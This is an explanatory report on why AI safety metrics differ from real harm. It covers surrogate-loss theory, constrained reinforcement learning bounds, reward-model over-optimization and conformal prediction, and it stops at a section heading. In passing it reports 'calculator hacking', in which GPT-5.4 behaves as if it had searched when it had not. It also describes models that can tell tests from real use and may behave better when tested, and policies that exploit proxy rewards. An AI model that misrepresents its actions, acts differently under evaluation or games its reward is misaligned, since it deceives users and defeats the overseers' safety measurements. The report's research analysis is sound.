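# Reporting the Gap Between AI Safety Measures and Actual Harm

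## Safety surrogates, true risk and where the gap comes from

AI developers usually cannot measure the harm a system will do before they release it, so they measure something else that they hope will track it. For example, a company about to release a chatbot might collect test prompts, run the new model on them, and have a second language model, the judge, label each reply safe or unsafe. The company then publishes the share of replies labeled unsafe, say 2%. Any actual harm happens later, to people typing their own questions, and some of it (a worsened eating disorder, a bad medical decision) may surface months after the conversation or never come to the company's attention.

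The 2% is a surrogate, a measurable quantity that developers optimize or test in place of the harm they care about. The system's true risk is the expected harm when people use it after release. The gap is the true risk minus the reported value of the surrogate, so a positive gap means that the published figure understates the harm. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, uses "proxy" and "target construct" for roughly the same concepts as "surrogate" and "true risk".

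A model's rate of unsafe replies in safety tests can be very different from its rate in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared OpenAI's published test results with how its models later behaved in ChatGPT. On the self-harm test prompts, 1.3% of GPT-5.4's replies were unsafe. In the sampled ChatGPT traffic, the rate was 3.7 per 100,000 replies, about 350 times lower. OpenAI picks the test prompts because they made earlier models misbehave, so the gap is not a sign of dishonesty. But the test rate does not predict the rate in use, and it can also miss changes. For extremist content, the test rate stayed at 0.0% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, while the rate in use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. Even the rates in use are based on a language model's labels, so neither set of rates measures harm to anyone.

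### Splitting the gap into three parts

Four quantities are enough to keep track of what goes wrong. Call the surrogate measured on n test cases S_n. Its mean over all the cases that the same test procedure could have produced is S_P, and its mean over the cases that arise in use is S_Q. The true risk is H_Q. Then

H_Q − S_n = (S_P − S_n) + (S_Q − S_P) + (H_Q − S_Q).

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation holds for any system and test as long as all four quantities are in the same unit, such as a fraction of replies. The difference S_P − S_n is the sampling error, S_Q − S_P is the distribution shift, and H_Q − S_Q is the measurement error.

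Here is the chatbot again, with invented numbers:

| Quantity | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| S_n | Share of 1,000 test replies that the judge labels unsafe | 2.0% |
| S_P | Share the judge would label unsafe over endless prompts of the same kind | 2.4% |
| S_Q | Share the judge would label unsafe among replies to real users | 0.9% |
| H_Q | Share of replies to real users that contribute to harm | 1.5% |

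The sampling error is +0.4 percentage points, the distribution shift −1.5 and the measurement error +0.6, which makes a gap of −0.5. The published 2% therefore slightly overstates the true risk of 1.5%, and it is this close only because the errors partly offset each other. Suppose the company then opens the chatbot to a new group of users whose questions are as hard as the test prompts. S_Q rises to 2.4%, the judge still misses 0.6 points of harm, and the true risk becomes 3.0%. The gap is now +1.0, even though the company has not changed the model or the test.

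Sampling error is the part of the gap that statisticians know best. With 20 unsafe replies in 1,000, the usual 95% confidence interval for S_P runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%, and four times as many prompts would halve its width. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for accuracy scores as the one between S_n and S_P. They separate a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and the two can differ meaningfully.

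That interval doesn't account for the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models label 141 replies to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and their disagreements over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Adding prompts but keeping one judge removes none of the first component. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals therefore captured the right value less often as the test set grew, because they narrowed around one judge's scores. In the identity above, S_n, S_P and S_Q all come from a single judge, so that judge's peculiarities are part of measurement error.

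Distribution shift includes differences between the test environment and the real one, as well as changes in what people ask. Williams and colleagues tried to reduce it by taking real conversations with an older model, cutting them off after a user's message, and having the unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later counted 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. If the environments had matched perfectly, the change in users' conversations would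 not have made any forecast wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

Measurement error is the hardest part of the gap to estimate, because S_Q can be known exactly while H_Q stays unknown. Judges mislabel some replies, which a comparison with human labels can reveal. Even correct labels would not give H_Q, since a reply can break a content rule without hurting anyone. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, points out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures in use, and reports how that number changes as the definition widens from harmful replies alone to include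 missing refusals and then gibberish. At millions of queries a day, even a small difference in the definition changes the expected count substantially.

Finding the measurement error requires a measure of harm that does not come from the surrogate. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest independently adjudicated harm, among other options, and warn against using the same judge for both the surrogate and the harm measure, because the judge's mistakes would appear in both and look like agreement.

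### A surrogate with a proof behind it

In one corner of machine learning, the relation between a surrogate and its target is a theorem. Consider a filter that sorts messages into harmful (y = +1) and harmless (y = −1). For each message x it computes a number f(x), and the sign of that number is its decision. The developer cares about the 0-1 error, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Minimizing this directly is computationally intractable for many kinds of classifier, because the error jumps from 0 to 1 and gives an algorithm no slope to follow. So developers often minimize the hinge loss instead:

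hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y·f(x)).

The hinge loss is at least 1 when the decision is wrong, because y·f(x) is then zero or negative, and it is at least 0 when the decision is right. It is therefore never below the 0-1 error, so the average hinge loss over a set of messages is at least the share of mistakes in that set. For example, an average of 0.10 means that at most 10% of the decisions are wrong.

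This ceiling can be loose, and it leaves open whether driving the hinge loss down leads to the best possible filter. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, answered that for a whole family of surrogate losses. Some mistakes are unavoidable, because identical messages can carry different labels. They therefore compared excesses: the filter's error rate minus the lowest rate any filter could reach, and its surrogate loss minus the lowest surrogate loss any filter could reach. Their result is

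ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate loss,

where ψ is a function that one can work out from the formula of the loss. For the hinge loss ψ leaves its input unchanged, so the excess error is never larger than the excess hinge loss.

Suppose, for example, that 70% of the people who send a particular message mean harm. The best decision is "harmful", which has an error rate of 0.3 and a lowest possible average hinge loss of 0.6. If a filter decides "harmless" instead, its error rate is 0.7 and its average hinge loss is at least 1.0. The wrong decision therefore raises both the error rate and the lowest possible average hinge loss by 0.4.

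Other losses give a weaker guarantee. For the exponential loss, which the AdaBoost algorithm uses, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²). An excess surrogate loss of 0.02 allows an excess error of almost 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the hinge loss. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that this bound cannot be tightened, because for any excess error there are cases that come arbitrarily close to it.

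The inequality is useful only if the loss is "classification-calibrated", meaning that wherever one label is more likely than the other, a filter that picks the less likely label has a strictly higher expected surrogate loss than the minimum achievable. A convex loss (one whose graph never curves downward) is calibrated exactly when its graph has a single, downward slope at zero. A loss that falls steadily but has a kink at zero can fail this test, and minimizing it can then produce the wrong decision.

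In the identity, calibration addresses only the part of the measurement error that comes from replacing one loss formula with another. The inequality compares averages over an entire population, so it leaves out sampling error, and it uses the same population on both sides, so it leaves out distribution shift. Both losses also use the same label y. If y is a judge's opinion and not the harm itself, a filter can reach the lowest possible error and still reproduce all of the judge's mistakes.

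### Bounds, estimates and diagnostics

A mismatch term is an explicit bound on one part of the gap, or an estimate of that part. Bounds and estimates are worth distinguishing from each other and from a mere warning that a gap exists.

A bound is an inequality that holds whenever its assumptions hold, sometimes only with a stated probability. Williams and colleagues, for example, sampled roughly 700,000 replies to rule out any new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 above a certain frequency. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear fewer than ten times in such a sample with a probability of at most 0.5%. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. Their automated audit found no new behaviour, so they could put a ceiling on the rate. The arithmetic is sound, but it rests on the assumption that the audit catches every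 new behaviour that appears ten times or more. The evidence for that assumption is thin, since it consists of one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit picked out in retrospect.

An estimate with an interval, like the 1.1% to 2.9% above, gives a most likely value and a range around it. Estimates and bounds overlap, since the upper end of a well-made interval is a bound that holds with high probability. In practice, an estimate is meant to describe the typical case, while a bound has to hold in the worst case its assumptions allow and is usually further from the truth.

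A diagnostic shows that part of the gap may be present, but not how large it is. Williams and colleagues asked a language model to tell tests from real use by reading transcripts. It correctly classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests, and misclassified 5.38% of those from real use as tests. A model that can tell the difference might behave better when tested, so the result is a reason to distrust test scores, but no one can convert it into a correction to the unsafe rate. Bounds and diagnostics work well together. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends that a language model making decisions abstain whenever its uncertainty passes a threshold certified on held-out data. It also recommends running statistical tests for drift alongside, because the certified threshold becomes less reliable as current cases diverge from those data.

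A bound is vacuous if it is no tighter than what was known without it. For example, an average hinge loss of 1.2 guarantees only that the filter's error rate is at most 120%, and no error rate can exceed 100% anyway. If a loss is not calibrated, the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues can reduce to "zero is at most the excess loss", however large the error. Whether a bound is vacuous also depends on prior knowledge. A ceiling of 40% on unsafe replies is informative for an untested system, but not for one whose rate is already known from its logs to be under 1%. A guarantee can also be empty in practice because, as *SHIFT-JEV* notes, a system that abstains on every case never exceeds its error budget. A report of few violations therefore needs to include the share of cases answered.

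### Training against a surrogate

The chatbot's unsafe rate measures a finished system, whereas the hinge loss is used to train the filter. Developers train chatbots against surrogates too, often through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. At each step the system observes a state and takes an action, and the score that follows is its reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over time, often with later rewards counting for less. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the language model. Over many thousands of repetitions, training makes replies with high scores more probable.

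People cannot score that many replies, so developers collect a limited number of human ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the system then maximizes a model of human judgement rather than human judgement itself.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar general form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this version to AI benchmarks.

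The law is a rule of thumb, and there is some theory about when it holds. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example in which happiness and beauty both matter but only happiness can be measured. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of the other. Starting from 3 units of each, an optimizer that targets only happiness raises it to about 4.25 and lets beauty fall to zero, so the total drops from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from 2 units of each, the same optimizer raises the total from 4 to about 4.25. Fully optimizing the surrogate is certain to make things worse if some unmeasured good is present at the start and losing all of it would outweigh every possible gain elsewhere. Neth thinks this condition is often met. The argument addresses where optimization ends up, but not how soon the damage begins.

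*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines how extreme values affect optimization. Hard optimization selects the cases with the highest scores. If extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the error (the difference between the score and the goal), those cases tend to be good and optimization stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, the top scores increasingly reflect error, and further optimization becomes useless and eventually harmful.

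Training on a surrogate therefore changes the gap as well as the score. It lowers S_n by design, but H_Q may or may not fall with it. It also causes distribution shift, because the new policy writes different replies. A reward model that learned from ratings of an early policy's replies then scores text unlike anything the raters saw, and training has favoured the text it scores highly.

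## Theory: bounds on harm in constrained reinforcement learning

When training changes a policy, the existing safety data still describe the old one. Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning have derived bounds on the error from using these data to assess the new policy, and others have since tried to extend such bounds to costs learned from human ratings and to harm itself.

### A limit on expected cost

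The usual starting point is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a reinforcement learning problem in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version gives each step a cost as well as a reward, and sets a limit d on the total cost. For example, a simulated robot might earn 10 points for each apple it collects and incur a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. The developer wants the policy with the highest expected return J(π) among those that keep the expected total cost within the limit:

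maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

J_C(π) is the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, where c_t is the cost at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. If the cost at each step is at most 1, the sum can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

A developer could instead multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward, but the right weight is hard to guess. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this with a four-legged robot in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. With a weight of 1 the robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. With a constraint, the developer sets the acceptable cost and the algorithm chooses the weight.

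The constraint applies only to the cost function that the developer wrote. If that function leaves out some kind of harm, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still cause that harm.

### Predicting a new policy's cost from old data

During training, the developer has data from the current policy π and wants to know the cost of a candidate policy π′ before running it. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), estimates that cost with a surrogate.

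The derivation starts from an exact identity. Define the advantage A(s, a) as the extra cost to expect from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy from the start. Then

J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) × (average advantage over the states π′ visits and the actions π′ takes).

To account for the new policy's actions, the developer can reweight each action in the old data by how much more or less likely π′ is to take it. This doesn't correct for differences in the states visited, since π′ may steer the robot to places the old policy rarely reached. CPO therefore averages over the old policy's states. This surrogate is exact when the two policies are identical and a good approximation while they are close.

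To bound the error, one has to work out how far the states can drift:

1. CPO limits each update so that the average KL divergence between the new and old action probabilities (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) is at most δ. It follows that the average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, is at most √(δ/2).
2. Different actions lead to different states, and the differences accumulate over time. Summed over all states, the visit frequencies differ by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance.
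3. Let ε be the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. A given difference in visit frequencies can then change the average advantage by at most ε times that difference.

Multiplying these factors together, along with the 1/(1 − γ) from the identity, gives Proposition 2 of the paper:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

The second term is a mismatch term. It bounds the distribution shift that a single training update causes. With δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and a cost between 0 and 1 per step, it comes to:

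| Discount factor γ | Mismatch term | Highest possible total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 563 | 200 |

At γ = 0.9 the bound is informative, since it guarantees that a policy with a cost limit of 2 will incur a cost of at most 3.3. At γ = 0.99 it is vacuous because it exceeds the highest possible cost. The mismatch term grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), while the highest possible cost grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). For these values of δ and ε, the mismatch term exceeds the highest possible cost once γ passes about 0.986.

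The last row matters because Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. Whether the bound was vacuous there depends on ε, which is a maximum over every possible state and so can't be determined from a sample of states. If ε stayed at 0.1, reducing the mismatch term to 10 would require a δ about 3,000 times smaller, and training would be very slow.

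In theory, an update that penalizes moving away from the old policy is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint. Its steps are impractically small when γ is close to 1, so CPO drops the penalty and only caps the distance from the old policy. The algorithm also estimates everything from samples and replaces the constraint with a linear approximation. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by including in the cost a learned prediction of whether the robot was about to enter an unsafe state.

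### How far experiments exceeded the limit

In practice CPO did much better than its worst case. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip, or to gather apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit in every task, and almost exactly at it for the simplest robot. They describe even the policies trained without the safety margin as nearly satisfying the constraint, but they plot the excess without stating its size. The comparison method, primal-dual optimization, raises a penalty while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. It kept the four-legged robot roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost jumped before the penalty could adjust.

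When a single violation would be a disaster, keeping the cost close to the limit is not enough. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested CPO on Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost per episode fell to 0.5. With a limit of zero, CPO never reached zero, even after training had converged, and neither did a common primal-dual method. *AutoCost* then tested negative limits, which no policy could meet. With CPO, a limit of −0.1 brought the cost near zero and a limit of −1.0 brought it to zero, but the robot earned much less reward. Negative limits did not help the primal-dual method.

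An expected cost can also hide rare episodes with very high costs. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, constrain the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. They bound this probability using only the mean and variance of the cost, with an inequality that holds for any distribution. If the threshold is 100, the permitted probability of exceeding it is 5% and the expected cost is 50, the method accepts a policy only if the standard deviation is below about 11.5. A normally distributed cost would meet the same target with a standard deviation of 30. The method is therefore conservative, and in their experiments it committed no violations during training in environments that allowed a safe policy. Their worst-case bound on a single update contains the same factor √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)² as CPO's, so it has the same problem with long horizons.

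### When the cost is itself a model

No method counts a chatbot's harmful replies as reliably as a simulator counts a robot's collisions with bombs. Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (Safe RLHF), which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore uses a learned cost. Raters compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and say separately which is more helpful and which is more harmful. Developers train a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmfulness judgments. The chatbot then learns to maximize the average reward score while keeping the average cost score at or below zero.

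Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished chatbot meets this limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds such a guarantee. Its method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF, splits the prompts into a training set (72,000 prompts in one experiment) and a smaller set held back for a final test (4,000).

Training uses a pessimistic constraint. The average cost score plus a multiple of the standard deviation must be below the limit, not just the average. The multiple is large because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same prompts, and some will look safe by luck. A model that meets this stricter constraint is more likely to pass the final test.

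For the test, the trained model answers the m held-out prompts and the cost model scores the replies. The method then computes an upper confidence limit on the expected score,

U = mean score + t × (standard deviation / √m),

where t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for a 10% tolerance and a large m. If U is at most zero, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model. For example, suppose the mean score is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. With 4,000 held-out prompts, U is about −0.1 and the model passes. With 400 prompts, U is about +0.12 and the same model fails, because there is too little evidence that it meets the limit.

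Under the theorem, the method returns a model with an expected score above the limit in at most 10% of all runs, including runs that return nothing. If every candidate were unsafe, up to 10% could still pass the test, and every returned model would be unsafe.

Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials at the 10% tolerance and saw no failures. A method that failed 10% of the time would have no failures in 30 independent trials about 4% of the time, so this result by itself rules out only failure rates above roughly 10%. The trials also resampled a single dataset, which makes them less informative than 30 trials on fresh data. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches a bad model. A second experiment did show a difference between the two methods, though with only one run at each setting. Safe RLHF met cost limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed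 −9 and −12, while the high-confidence version met all five.

All of these experiments used the cost model to determine what counted as a failure. For a partly independent check, Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two methods' replies to 100 new prompts. GPT-4 rated the high-confidence model's reply as more harmless in 46% of cases, less harmless in 29%, and equally harmless in 25%. If the two models were equally harmless, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 6% of such comparisons. This is modest evidence of an improvement, and GPT-4's ratings are also a surrogate for actual harm.

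### What the high-confidence theorem leaves out

The proof requires each held-out score to be an unbiased estimate of the quantity being bounded. This holds trivially because Chittepu and colleagues define that quantity as the cost model's expected score. Human harm does not appear in the theorem. If the cost model gives low scores to confident but dangerous medical advice, a chatbot that gives such advice can pass the test at any confidence level.

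Training also doesn't determine where zero lies on the cost model's scale. The model learns only from comparisons between replies to the same prompt, and its training loss depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons just as well. The original Safe RLHF has extra loss terms that push the scores of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless replies below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, which makes it hard to say what "an average score below zero" means in terms of harm.

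An average can also hide bad cases. If 95% of replies score −1 and 5% score +10, the mean is −0.45, so the model satisfies the constraint.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the held-out prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for instance when harmful requests become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection. The theorem therefore accounts for sampling error but doesn't limit the rest of the gap between measured and actual harm.

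### Correlated proxies: from a score to the true goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that includes the true goal. They consider a system trained on a proxy reward when the developer cares about a different, unmeasured true reward. For safety, the true reward could be the negative of harm. They start from a base policy, such as a chatbot before reinforcement learning or ordinary human driving. The proxy and the true reward have a correlation r greater than zero over what the base policy does.

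In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars influence traffic on a highway. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, high speeds and short commutes are correlated. A policy trained hard on average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait forever. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under human driving did not reveal the problem.

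The bound takes only a few lines to derive. Rescale the proxy P and the true reward T so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Then split the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and a remainder e:

P = r·T + e.

Under the base policy, e has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Now average both sides over what the new policy does. The averages of P and T are the gains over the base policy, in standard deviations, so

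proxy gain = r × true gain + average of e.

The danger is that most of the proxy gain comes from e. How large its average can become depends on how far the new policy has moved, which the chi-squared divergence measures:

χ² = sum over all state-action pairs of (new frequency − base frequency)² / base frequency.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of e is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Putting this into the equation and dividing by r gives

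true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r,

which is Theorem 5.1 of the paper.

If r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain at χ² = 1 is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = +0.5 standard deviations. At χ² = 4 it is at least (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy despite the same proxy gain. The proxy gain can never exceed √χ², so a gain of 1 requires χ² to be at least 1, and +0.5 is the highest lower bound possible for these values of r and proxy gain.

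A policy that drops half of the base policy's behaviour and does the other half twice as often has a χ² of 1. A policy that keeps a fifth has a χ² of 4, and one that keeps a thousandth has a χ² of 999. In that last case, even a correlation of 0.99 leaves a penalty of about 4.5 standard deviations. Picking the top thousandth of a proxy with a bell-shaped distribution yields a gain of only about 3.4 standard deviations, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. If the new policy does something that the base policy never did, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

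### Experiments with the chi-squared penalty

The theorem suggests a training method that maximizes the proxy minus a penalty on √χ². Chatbot developers already apply a similar penalty based on the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength they tried. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

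| Setting | Base policy | Proxy only, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

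Training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward below the base policy's in all five settings. The chi-squared penalty raised it above the base policy's in all five, while the KL penalty on actions did little or nothing for the pandemic and insulin policies. In the insulin simulation, the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less at each step. Each action stays close to the base policy's, which keeps the KL penalty small, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Small changes in actions add up to a large change in states, as in CPO's bound. A chatbot that gives a single reply to each prompt has no later states to drift into, and the choice between the two penalties made only a small difference there.

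These results are stronger evidence for the method than for the bound. Laidlaw and colleagues could compare penalty strengths because they knew the true reward, which a developer would not know. In the chatbot setting, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, a setup taken from earlier experiments on over-optimized reward models. They did not train a chatbot directly on this larger model as a reference, because they found that with enough optimization a chatbot could exploit it too.

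### What it would take to publish r

To report r for a safety score, a developer would need a random sample of the base policy's behaviour, with the score and an independent measure of harm for each case. For a chatbot, this means sampling replies to real users' prompts and having people assess what each reply led to. If the assessors judge only the text, r is the correlation between the score and their judgments.

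When harm is common enough to vary within the sample, the sampling error in the correlation is manageable. With 400 cases and a measured correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.83. Using the lower end in the example above reduces the guaranteed gain only from 0.5 to 0.46.

The correlation r is much harder to estimate when harm is rare. If one reply in 10,000 contributes to harm, a sample of 400 will probably contain no such reply, and r is then undefined. The developer would need to assess several hundred thousand replies to find a few dozen harmful ones, and r would still depend heavily on those few. Sampling more suspicious replies would help, but only if the developer then reweighted the sample to match the base policy's behaviour.

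Besides the correlation, a reader needs the proxy gain and χ² to apply the formula, and the standard deviation of harm under the base policy to convert the result into units of harm. For a chatbot, the developer can estimate χ² from the probabilities that the old and new models assign to sampled replies, but a few replies with extreme probability ratios can dominate the estimate. The theorem compares the new policy only with the base policy, so a reader who wants to know the total expected harm must also know how much harm the base policy causes.

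### Bounds from human judgments and outcomes

Three papers from 2026 do not use the learned cost model. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that such models can be misspecified or overfit, and that they become unreliable when the policy changes. In their method, evaluators judge conversations directly during training. To turn yes-or-no answers into numbers, they assume that each conversation has a hidden harmlessness value and that a known formula, the link function, converts that value's distance from the limit into the probability that an evaluator approves. With the most common link function, 73% approval means that the value is about 1 unit on the safe side of the limit.

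*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee using the same kind of judgments. With high probability, every policy the method runs during training stays within the limits, including the slightly altered policies it tries out to find a direction for improvement. The method estimates how much room is left before each limit, uses the pessimistic end of the estimate, and keeps each step too small to use up that room. It needs a starting policy known to be safe, and it assumes that whenever a policy is close to one or more limits, some small change moves it away from all of them at once.

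In a language-model experiment, Chen and colleagues compared the new, cautious method with a primal-dual method. The primal-dual method exceeded the limit in 43.5% of its training iterations, while the cautious method never did. The helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with the cautious method and to 2.94 with the primal-dual method.

Repeating this experiment with human evaluators would be hard. Although it adjusted only eight parameters of the model, a full run takes about 79 million safety judgments (1,024 replies per iteration, 256 evaluators per reply and 300 iterations). Chen and colleagues simulated the evaluators using an existing cost model and the assumed link function, so the experiment could not test whether real people's answers fit that function. If people consistently fail to notice some kind of harm, the method keeps perceived harm within the limit but does not bound actual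 harm.

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) define harm by outcomes instead of opinions, counting a person as harmed when the chosen action leaves them worse off than a reference action would have. In their example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Always operating gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Operating only the first time gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate from a half to a quarter. To learn such trade-offs, their algorithm subtracts a multiple of the estimated harm rate from the outcome.

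The harm rate is hard to estimate because nobody ever observes the same patient's outcomes under both treatments. Li and colleagues assume that the recorded data include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the result. They must also assume a value for ρ, the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments, which cannot be estimated from such data. Suppose surgery is better by 1 unit on average and outcomes under each treatment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Their formula gives a harm rate of 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5, and about 1% if ρ is 0.9. All three are consistent with the same records, so Li and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of values of ρ.

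The theorem bounds the difference in total harm between the learned policy and the optimal policy for the chosen trade-off. The bound shrinks as the amount of data grows, and it shrinks faster if few states have a best action that is only slightly better than the next best. The theorem does not bound the harm that the optimal policy itself causes. That harm depends on how much weight the developer gave it.

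Li and colleagues applied the method to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy trained only on outcomes had an estimated harm rate of 26.8%. Depending on ρ and the weight on harm, their method reduced this rate to between 6.5% and 13.0%, while the average outcome fell from 6.06 to between 4.90 and 5.70. They computed these harm rates with the same formula they used in training, so the reductions are only as reliable as the formula's assumptions.

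## Theory: what conformal prediction guarantees and how the guarantee weakens

High-Confidence Safe RLHF uses held-out prompts to decide whether a finished chatbot passes a test. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, uses held-out calibration cases to set a threshold, such as how suspicious a reply must look before a filter blocks it. Its guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is and whatever distribution the data come from, provided the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source meet this condition, but cases from before and after a change in a product's users usually do not.

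### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model predicts how severe a panel of human raters will judge a chatbot's reply to be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The developer wants a range around each prediction that contains the panel's rating for 90% of new replies, so the permitted error rate α is 0.1. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, takes four steps:

1. Collect n calibration replies that the model did not train on, together with the panel's ratings.
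2. Give each one a score, here the absolute difference between the predicted and the actual rating.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this value q.
4. For a new reply, form the prediction set, which contains every rating whose score would be at most q. Here that is the prediction plus or minus q.

With 19 calibration replies, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 12 points and the model predicts a severity of 40, the range runs from 28 to 52. For a yes-or-no label, the prediction set can contain "safe", "unsafe" or both. A developer might send replies whose set contains both labels to a person.

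To prove the guarantee, we add the new reply's unknown score to the 19 calibration scores. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The range misses the panel's rating only if the new score ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. In general, the coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the true answer, is at least k/(n + 1) and therefore at least 1 − α. Without ties it is also less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the method is not overly cautious. The proof assumes nothing about the model's quality, so a bad model still gets 90% coverage, but its ranges are wide.

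The rank k can't exceed n, so the method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases. With fewer, the only valid range is the whole scale. An error rate of 10% requires 9 cases, but an error rate of 1 in 100,000 requires 99,999. The self-harm failures that OpenAI counted in ChatGPT traffic occurred at a rate of that order of magnitude.

### Controlling an expected loss

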